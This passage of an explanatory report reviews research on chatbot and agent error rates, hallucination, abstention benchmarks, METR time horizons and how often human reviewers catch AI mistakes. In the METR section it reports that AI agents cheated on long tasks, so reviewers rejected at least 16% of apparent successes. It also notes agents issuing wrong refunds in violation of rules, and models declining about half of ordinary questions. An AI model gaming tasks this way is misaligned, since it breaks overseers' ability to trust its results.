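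The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. That figure includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, appeared in 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. The 20% is closer to what most people would call an error rate. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other chatbot, but EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing.

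The EBU reports some improvement since the BBC's first study, from February 2025, but cautions against a direct comparison because the second study involved many publishers. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes a Polish repeat with similar results. Her research organisation presented it in January 2026. Vendors have replaced many of their models since these tests, so the percentages may be too high for current chatbots. News is also a hard subject because the facts keep changing. A firm that uses a chatbot to summarise its own contracts should expect a different error rate, which might be higher or lower.

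Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. A benchmark that checks only facts would miss these failures.

The evidence on legal research tools is weaker. Charlotin's database shows that products made for lawyers produce false citations, but it doesn't show how often. A law firm would learn more by testing a product on fifty questions that its own lawyers have already researched.

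### Why models guess

Chatbots would be much safer if they admitted when they didn't know something. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to the two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text, which works well for spelling and grammar because they follow patterns. Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's and has to have seen it, probably more than once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

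The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model's own probabilities serve to sort them. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate when producing statements ≥ 2 × error rate when judging them − small corrections.

One correction is small when false statements far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other is small when the model's probabilities fit the training text well. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will misjudge nearly half of them, and the formula then implies that nearly all the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

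The result doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished chatbot, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. Developers could use the second stage of training to teach a chatbot to admit when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had too little reason to do this, because most benchmarks reward guessing, like exams without negative marking. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

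A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs *k* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

*k* / (1 + *k*).

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for declining to answer, a model that loses one point for a wrong answer should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If it loses nine points, the threshold is 90%. Anyone deploying a model would presumably want a much higher threshold for drug doses than for advertising slogans, and a single benchmark can't reflect both.

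### Attempts to reward admitting ignorance

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind, with 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law, and an index that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces an example question asking for the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Few users ask anything so obscure, and the benchmark tests what models remember without a search engine. It is therefore better for comparing how models behave at the limits of their knowledge than for predicting how often they will be wrong in office work.

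Kalai and colleagues doubted that extra benchmarks of this kind would be enough. They wanted to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because developers compete on those. Otherwise, a developer whose model answers "I don't know" will do better on a specialised test but worse in the rankings customers see.

Some developers have made progress in getting models to abstain instead of guessing. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on a family of models designed for Arabic, measures how often a model abstains when it doesn't give the right answer. In those cases, all six Jais 3 models mostly abstained, in both Arabic and English, while two of the three leading models compared mostly guessed. These are the developer's own figures, for models set to reason at length before answering. The measure also favours a model that has little knowledge but abstains often, so the report plots the score against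 each model's knowledge.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that a model can make fewer errors by abstaining more often, without giving fewer correct answers. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the benchmark's subjects correctly, but Llama abstained more often and gave false answers in 30% of cases, compared with 59% for Gemma. However, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of the questions. A lawyer may accept that for obscure precedents, but a chatbot that refused half of her ordinary questions would be of little use. *KGHaluBench* recommends that models at least tell users where to find reliable information when they decline.

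### Whether agents' failures are predictable

To measure more than accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

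Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, and asked each agent to rate its confidence when it finished. Over two years of new models, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, according to the team's results website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

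The tracker shows how unpredictable even good agents are. It scores consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, then averages the scores over all tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one with four successes in five attempts scores 0.36. The agents' averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. A score of 0.87 means that even the most consistent agent had mixed results over five attempts on between 14% and 20% of tasks. An early version of the paper reported consistency scores that were too low, because its faulty formula gave a zero to every task with mixed results.

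Results might be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests, because the researchers turned off, where they could, the deliberate randomness with which models choose their words. Some variation still remained. When the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the agents lost between 4% and 24% of their original accuracy. An organization that tests a chatbot with one carefully written instruction may therefore get better results than staff who each phrase the request in their own way.

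Calibration has improved noticeably. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 64 percentage points for the worst agent to 7 for the best, and recent models generally did better. Discrimination has improved much less. An agent's discrimination score is how often it was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than chance. The agents scored between 54% and 75%. The most accurate agent, which succeeded on 80% of tasks, had one of the lowest scores, at 54%.

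This is a serious problem for any plan to review only the outputs a chatbot is unsure about. With that agent, a manager who sent the less confident half of the results to a reviewer would find only slightly more errors than if she had picked half at random. She might do better with another agent or kind of task, but she would have to test this first.

The results on severity are more encouraging. On the customer service tasks, recent models broke rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues left these results out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well on average. An AI model judged the violations, so the severity ratings may contain errors.

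In Rabanser and colleagues' data, the four most accurate agents on the tracker also had the four highest consistency scores. This gives some support to the view that models will become reliable as they become more accurate, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but point out that current ones are far from perfect. The same four agents also had discrimination scores from 54% to 75%, almost the full range, so greater accuracy did not reliably make errors easier to foresee.

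Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for conclusions about office work, and the researchers ran each with only one set of supporting software. The tracker did not yet include Claude Opus 4.8 when Princeton published the final results. Newer models may have improved on the weak points, but a deployer shouldn't infer that from an accuracy score.

### The price of a higher success rate

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, shows how much shorter tasks must be for agents to complete them more reliably. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a human expert. Agents usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve to each agent's results to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it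 would succeed four times out of five.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. This means that the model would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert that long, usually in much less time than the expert. It doesn't mean that the model can safely work alone for 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A user who wants four successes in five, rather than one in two, therefore has to give it tasks less than a fifth as long.

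Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives central estimates for several models from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

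The ranking of models can depend on the success rate required. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The estimates are too uncertain to be sure that Gemini is better at 80%, but a buyer who saw only the 50% figures would think Opus was far ahead.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and the plausible range for Mythos is 8.5 to 55 hours. The 80% figure is more certain because METR has many more tasks of about three hours, though its range is still 1.6 to 6.7 hours.

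One failure in five is far too many for most important work, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If METR's curve for Mythos held up to 99%, the horizon there would be three or four minutes. This extrapolates well beyond the data, so the true figure could be much longer or shorter. Still, it shows why a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean Mythos can be trusted with two days' work.

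METR's tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks specific outcomes. Some agents also cheat. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR considered neither figure robust.

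Horizons have been growing quickly at both the 50% and 80% success levels. In April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours, and a few weeks later METR reported twice that for Mythos. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. Better models can therefore handle longer tasks at a given success rate, but users who want fewer failures still have to give them much shorter tasks.

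### Fifty steps at 99%

Long tasks are risky partly because they have many steps. Suppose an agent preparing a report has to complete 50 steps, such as finding a document, copying a figure or converting a currency, and one mistake spoils the report. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all 50 right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

About two reports in five would contain a mistake, even though the agent would get 99% of single steps right in a test. To get 99% of the reports right, the agent could fail at only about one step in 5,000.

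Steps are independent if success or failure at one doesn't change the chances at the others. But failures often cluster because some tasks are harder than others. If all the failed steps fell in the same 1% of reports, 99% of the reports would be right. If no report had more than one failed step, only 50% would be right. The average success rate per step is the same in both cases, so it alone doesn't determine how many reports are right.

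METR's results show this clustering at the level of whole tasks. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, only about one task in 64 would fail all six times. Trying again therefore helps with only some tasks. Deployers can at least keep the agent away from tasks it always fails in testing.

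Later steps can also be harder than earlier ones, which makes the 60% estimate too optimistic. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Bing Chat became erratic in long conversations, and that Microsoft responded by limiting their length. An early mistake can also do more damage, because the agent may base everything that follows on it.

The estimate is too pessimistic if the agent can find and fix its mistakes. If a check after each step let the agent catch and correct nine in ten failures, the failure rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and about 95% of the reports would be right. Programmers often have such checks because they can run the code. But an agent that misreads a statute at the third step of a legal memo may complete the remaining 47 steps without any check that would reveal the mistake.

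## Whether reviewers catch the errors

An agent's mistake in a legal memo does little harm if the lawyer reviewing it finds the mistake. To measure how often people find such mistakes, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves or use a model they expect to fail. They have done this with logic puzzles, film trivia and medical cases. In most experiments, people accepted more than half the wrong answers, though how far this applies to office work depends on the details of each study.

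### Puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at reasoning puzzles. Each puzzle had an obvious answer that was wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

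Most participants had a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. They could ask it whatever they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

The first experiment gave 359 people puzzles to solve in a university laboratory. The 121 people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of them. People with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they caught wrong advice about one time in five.

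The 79.8% overstates how many people the chatbot misled. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, so some people would have made the same mistakes alone. The 14-point gap between 45.8% and 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, so the damage when they did was probably nearer 27 points. But an employer who depends on reviewers should still care about the 79.8%, because an error gets through whether or not the reviewer would have made it herself.

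Participants also rejected 7.3% of the chatbot's correct answers. By the earlier inequality, their review would help only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 27% of the time. This estimate is rough because the people who consulted the chatbot may have been those who found the puzzles hardest. Even so, a reviewer who rarely rejects the chatbot's answers can still do more harm than good.

### Confidence, time pressure and payment

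People with a chatbot were more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without one. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence on each puzzle separately, and they were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. A manager who asks a reviewer how sure she is would therefore learn little about whether the chatbot has misled her.

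In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. On the one puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, the time limit cut the success rate from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit had no clear effect on how well people told good advice from bad, but people in a hurry who reject a wrong answer have little time to work out the right one. Participants with the time limit who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. With a correct chatbot, they did much better in 30 seconds than people without one did in unlimited time.

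The third experiment tested whether paying people for correct answers would make them more careful. Of 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

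Shaw and Nave also pooled the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People who reject a wrong answer don't always find the right one, so the table shows these two outcomes separately.

| | Accepted the wrong answer | Found the right answer | Gave a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three experiments | 73.2% | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| 30-second limit | about 80% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
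| Payment and feedback | 57.9% | 37.1% | about 5% |

Even the most motivated group accepted most of the errors. We don't know how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback, because the same people received both. The difference matters to employers, who can easily reward accuracy but can rarely tell a reviewer within seconds that she has approved a mistake.

People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who did well on a short intelligence test followed less of it, but the second experiment did not repeat that result. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns that organisations are most at risk when enthusiasm for AI is combined with reluctance to challenge its answers. An office that asks its keenest chatbot users to do the reviewing might create this combination.

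In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw describes the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. He and Nave tested one kind of puzzle in single sessions. Their participants were also trying to answer a question, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for mistakes.

### A model that was nearly always wrong

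Sometimes the best response to an unreliable answer is to admit not knowing. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when they have a chatbot. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also ask Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

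When nothing depended on the answers, people without the model declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with the model declined 1% to 6%. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* correctly reported a fall from 44% to 3%, but this was the largest fall in the five experiments.

Accuracy fell too, from 27.5% of questions to 9.2%. People with the model attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the model must have replaced some answers they would have got right by themselves. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

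These people lost nothing by answering wrongly, which may be why they copied the model's guess instead of declining. To address this, the last three experiments offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, so they could expect to make money by answering only if their chance of being right was above 50%. In the first of the three, people with the model still declined only 2% of the time. Their average confidence was 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed, but they were right only 17% of the time.

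Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice less often and got more answers right. In the last two experiments, which reminded them of the payment before every question, people with the model declined to answer 8% and 7% of the questions, while people without it declined about 40% under the same conditions. Larger payments might have had a larger effect.

In the final experiment, the model's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, much as AI answers now do in internet searches. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they saw no AI answer. Telling staff not to consult a chatbot may therefore not protect them from AI errors if other software shows them AI answers anyway.

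These experiments show how people respond to a bad model, but they don't measure how accurate current models are. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models often answered five of the six questions correctly. Participants had no warning that the model was nearly always wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked the answers up elsewhere. They say it is still untested whether people would be as reluctant to admit ignorance with a model that was usually right.

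### Doctors with faulty advice

Doctors know much more about diagnosis than most people know about film props, but that knowledge does not seem to protect them fully from an AI's errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI aid. Very experienced radiologists were right in 82.3% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 45.5% when it was wrong. The aid wasn't a chatbot and gave no persuasive explanation in conversation, yet its wrong suggestions seem to have led experts away from readings they could have got right.

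In a randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave physicians faulty advice from a language model. The physicians had been trained in AI literacy, meaning how AI works and where it fails, but the advice still misled them, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors' use of AI. Training is therefore not enough by itself, but the trial doesn't show how much it helped, because all the physicians had received it.

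Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. A common weakness is that researchers count how often doctors agree with a wrong suggestion without finding out how often they would have made the same mistake alone.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) avoided this problem. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an AI model. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 of them. The researchers planted no errors, because the cases were hard enough for the assistant to make its own. Its main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations.

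The doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 56.9% of cases when they could see it and in 40.4% when they couldn't, so most of the agreement had nothing to do with trusting the assistant. Hard cases mislead doctors and models in similar ways. This makes human review less effective even if automation bias is small, because reviewers will struggle to catch errors they would make themselves.

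The remaining difference, about 17 points after adjustment for doctors and cases, may be due to automation bias. But the study was too small to rule out chance, since the margin of error runs from 3 points in the other direction to 37 points.

The assistant helped the doctors overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain was largest in the hardest cases, while in the easiest quarter the doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant. This difference between hard and easy cases comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. The comparison also favoured the assistant, because the doctors without it couldn't look anything up, though they would in a real clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

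In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records. They did so first unaided, then again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning. The suggestions helped junior doctors and non-specialists enough that their results no longer differed significantly from those of the blood specialists, who did not improve significantly.

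Yu and colleagues call a response "biased" when the right diagnosis is missing from all ten suggestions, and report that the odds of a doctor failing to improve were about 46 times as high with these responses. Much of that increase follows from the definition, because a list that omits the right diagnosis can't supply it, and a doctor who didn't know it before will probably not know it afterwards. The analysis also combines doctors who got worse with doctors who stayed the same, and the margin of error runs from 6 to more than 5,000. The result is reasonable evidence that doctors rarely come up with a diagnosis the model omitted, but poor evidence of how often its suggestions lead them to abandon a correct one.

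Reading the model's reasoning didn't help the doctors reach the correct diagnosis when the model had left it out. They gave these responses much lower marks, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the marks don't show that they had noticed the problem before then.

### Better than whom?

A person working with a chatbot can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the chatbot alone. In the meta-analysis that supporters of autonomous medical AI cite, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared each human-AI team with the better of its two members. On average the teams did worse than that member, and the losses came where the AI was the stronger of the two.

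A possible explanation is that people who are better at a task than the AI can also tell when it is wrong. People who are worse at the task than the AI often can't, so some of their corrections replace right answers with wrong ones.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people using a chatbot did hardly better than the chatbot alone. People alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, the chatbot was designed to be right about half the time, and together they solved about 51%. They would have solved about 73% if they had accepted every right answer and relied on their own reasoning whenever the chatbot was wrong. In the third experiment, people given payment and feedback solved 63.3% with the chatbot available and 64.2% when they had to work without it. Their extra care roughly offset the harm from the chatbot's wrong answers, but they still did no better with the chatbot than without it.

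Based on the same data, if the chatbot were wrong only 10% of the time and people used it in the same way, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it. The chatbot alone would solve 90%. People would do better with the chatbot than without it as long as it was wrong less than about 64% of the time.

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis predate current chatbots, but later medical studies have found similar results. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained almost nothing from a model that outperformed them. In the Spanish study, doctors with the assistant did not differ significantly from the assistant alone.

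University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) reports that, in research on advice in general, people gave too much weight to their own judgement. They fell furthest short of the best possible result when the adviser was very good. Accepting a chatbot's bad advice and ignoring its good advice are both failures to tell which is which. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would lead them to accept less bad advice but ignore more good advice.

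Human and AI teams have done better at narrower tasks. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, also described by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two human readers, and their reading workload fell by 44%. This is stronger evidence than any of the experiments with planted errors, because the trial was large and the patients were real. It shows that people with AI can do better than people without it, but the trial had no group in which AI read the images alone. Marking a suspicious area on an X-ray is also very different from drafting a legal opinion.

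An employer deciding whether to give her staff a chatbot should compare their work with and without it. The chatbot's performance on its own matters only if she would seriously consider using it without staff, which the vendors' rules forbid for many decisions about people.

### From the laboratory to the office

None of these experiments measured what share of errors an office reviewer catches. The participants were solving a problem with a chatbot's help, and finding its errors was only a means to that end. Someone whose whole task is to find errors in a finished document might catch more of them, or might catch fewer because she hasn't worked on the problem and has no answer of her own to compare with the chatbot's.

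Some of the experiments also barred participants from looking things up. Shaw and Nave told those working online not to use outside aids, and the Spanish doctors had similar instructions. People answering the film questions may have searched for the answers, but nobody recorded whether they did. The puzzle and consultation experiments therefore mostly test whether people notice an error by thinking about the answer. A lawyer who searches a court database for every cited case will catch nearly all the invented ones, even if nothing about them seems odd. For errors of this kind, the laboratory figures greatly understate how many a reviewer who searches will catch, but they may be about right for one who only reads the draft.

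Errors were far more common in the laboratory than they should be in an office that uses chatbots sensibly. The chatbot was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in over a third of the Spanish consultations. If frequent errors make people suspicious, office reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors than participants did. But Shaw and Nave's participants showed little sign of growing suspicious when they got no feedback, so a lower error rate might not change that share much at first. Complacency that builds up over months of correct answers is probably the greater danger, and single sessions can't measure it.

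The effect of the low stakes is easier to predict, since they probably made participants less careful than professionals would be. Gains and losses of 10 cents made people somewhat more careful with the film questions, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more bad advice when they had both payment and feedback. Larger stakes, such as a professional's licence, would presumably help more, but the lawyers in Charlotin's database had their reputations at stake and still filed invented cases. A reviewer with a heavy workload may not have time to check, however much is at stake.

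Real reviewers usually know their subject better than Shaw and Nave's participants knew logic puzzles. But the mammogram readers show that experts still make many errors, and the Spanish doctors show that experts share some of the model's mistakes. Experts also usually work faster, which makes it harder to apply what they know. Under the 30-second limit, people replaced only 6.2% of the wrong answers with right ones.

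Reviewers may also lose expertise as they use the tools. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors had routinely used AI during bowel examinations to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When they worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had the AI. The study only compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. If the decline is real, a firm that tests its reviewers when it introduces a chatbot could find a year later that they catch fewer errors than they did in the test.

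## The conditions under which human review is reliable

The same reviewer may catch most errors in one kind of work and very few in another. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the reviewer is. Employers control some of these conditions, so they can help reviewers catch more errors, though this usually takes more time.

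### What a higher catch rate is worth

The number of errors left after review depends on how many the chatbot makes and what share of them reviewers catch. Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 documents and 50 are faulty. Reviewers who catch 20% of the faulty documents miss 40, and reviewers who catch 90% miss 5.

Now suppose a better model produces only 5 faulty documents in 1,000. If the reviewers still caught 90% of them, 0.5 faulty documents per 1,000 would go out. But the reviewers now see a fault only once in 200 documents, and if they get bored and catch only half, 2.5 per 1,000 will go out. That is half the earlier figure of 5, even though the model produces a tenth as many faulty documents.

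The better model still helps in this example, since it would leave only 5 faulty documents even without review. A smaller improvement could make the outcome worse. If the new model produced 10 faulty documents and the catch rate fell to 40%, 6 would remain, one more than with the old model.

Review also has to be worth the time and skill needed to establish whether an output is correct. If a document takes 60 minutes to write and 15 to check, using the chatbot saves 45 minutes before corrections. If a proper check takes 55 minutes, it saves only 5. If 5% of documents are faulty and each takes an hour to rewrite, corrections take an average of 3 minutes per document, which reduces the saving to 2 minutes.

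Two almost equally accurate systems can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The first system needed 96 more reviews per 1,000 tasks, presumably because it was harder to tell where it had failed.

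### Checking has to be easier than doing the work

People check more when checking takes little effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and this route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

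In small and medium-sized mazes, showing people a highlighted route made no clear difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer. Solving a large maze is slow, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is fairly quick. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than showing no route at all, probably because they are tedious to follow. In a small follow-up, the line changed colour after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

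Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. In line with this theory, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. If the theory is right, careless review is partly a reasonable response to badly designed work, and employers can reduce it by designing the work better.

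However, every wrong suggestion in these experiments had a flaw that anyone could see, whereas a chatbot's legal argument can be wrong without a visible flaw. Employers can make errors in some office work easier to see, as they were in the mazes, by having the chatbot quote the exact sentence it relies on, with a page number, or put its calculations in a spreadsheet with visible formulas. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends checking for each kind of error with the simplest mechanism that can detect it. For example, a program can confirm that 40 cited cases exist, which leaves the lawyer more time to read them.

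### Judging before seeing the answer

People who see the chatbot's answer first may never form their own view to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures.

When the AI was wrong, people working without it chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, but people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation did so only 8% of the time. Three other designs encouraged people to think first. One had them decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only on request. People using these designs were right 27% of the time, so the designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

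The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a pause. The designs also didn't improve overall accuracy. People were right 57% of the time with them and 56% with the simple explanations, so people using the designs must have accepted slightly less of the AI's good advice. Both groups did better than people without AI, who were right 42% of the time.

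In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's markings missed fewer cancers than people who saw the markings from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little if given afterwards.

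These findings are compatible if people who have made up their minds resist good advice as well as bad. Deciding first would then be most useful when the chatbot is often wrong, or when accepting a bad answer is much worse than rejecting a good one.

Working out the whole answer herself also takes a reviewer a lot of time, because it is most of the job. A manager could do this for one application in ten. For the rest, she could note what she expects before she opens the draft, such as the rough size of a figure or the two precedents that any competent brief would cite. The list may also help her notice omissions.

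### Expertise and an independent source

Expert reviewers can catch considerably more errors. Sánchez reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones when the suggestions they saw were wrong. The inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones. The two groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a manager who saw only those cases could not have told which readers were the safer reviewers.

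Knowing about AI may help less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The West Point participants were significantly less likely to follow wrong AI advice, though this may reflect how West Point selects its students rather than how it trains them. People with more of a background in AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, which is consistent with the trial in which a chatbot's faulty advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

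Experts can't recognise every false statement just by reading it. A pharmacist will notice a dose that is ten times too high, but may need a reference book to discover that a plausible dose is wrong. The source used for checking should be unlikely to repeat the chatbot's mistake, so a second chatbot or an AI-generated search summary is a poor choice.

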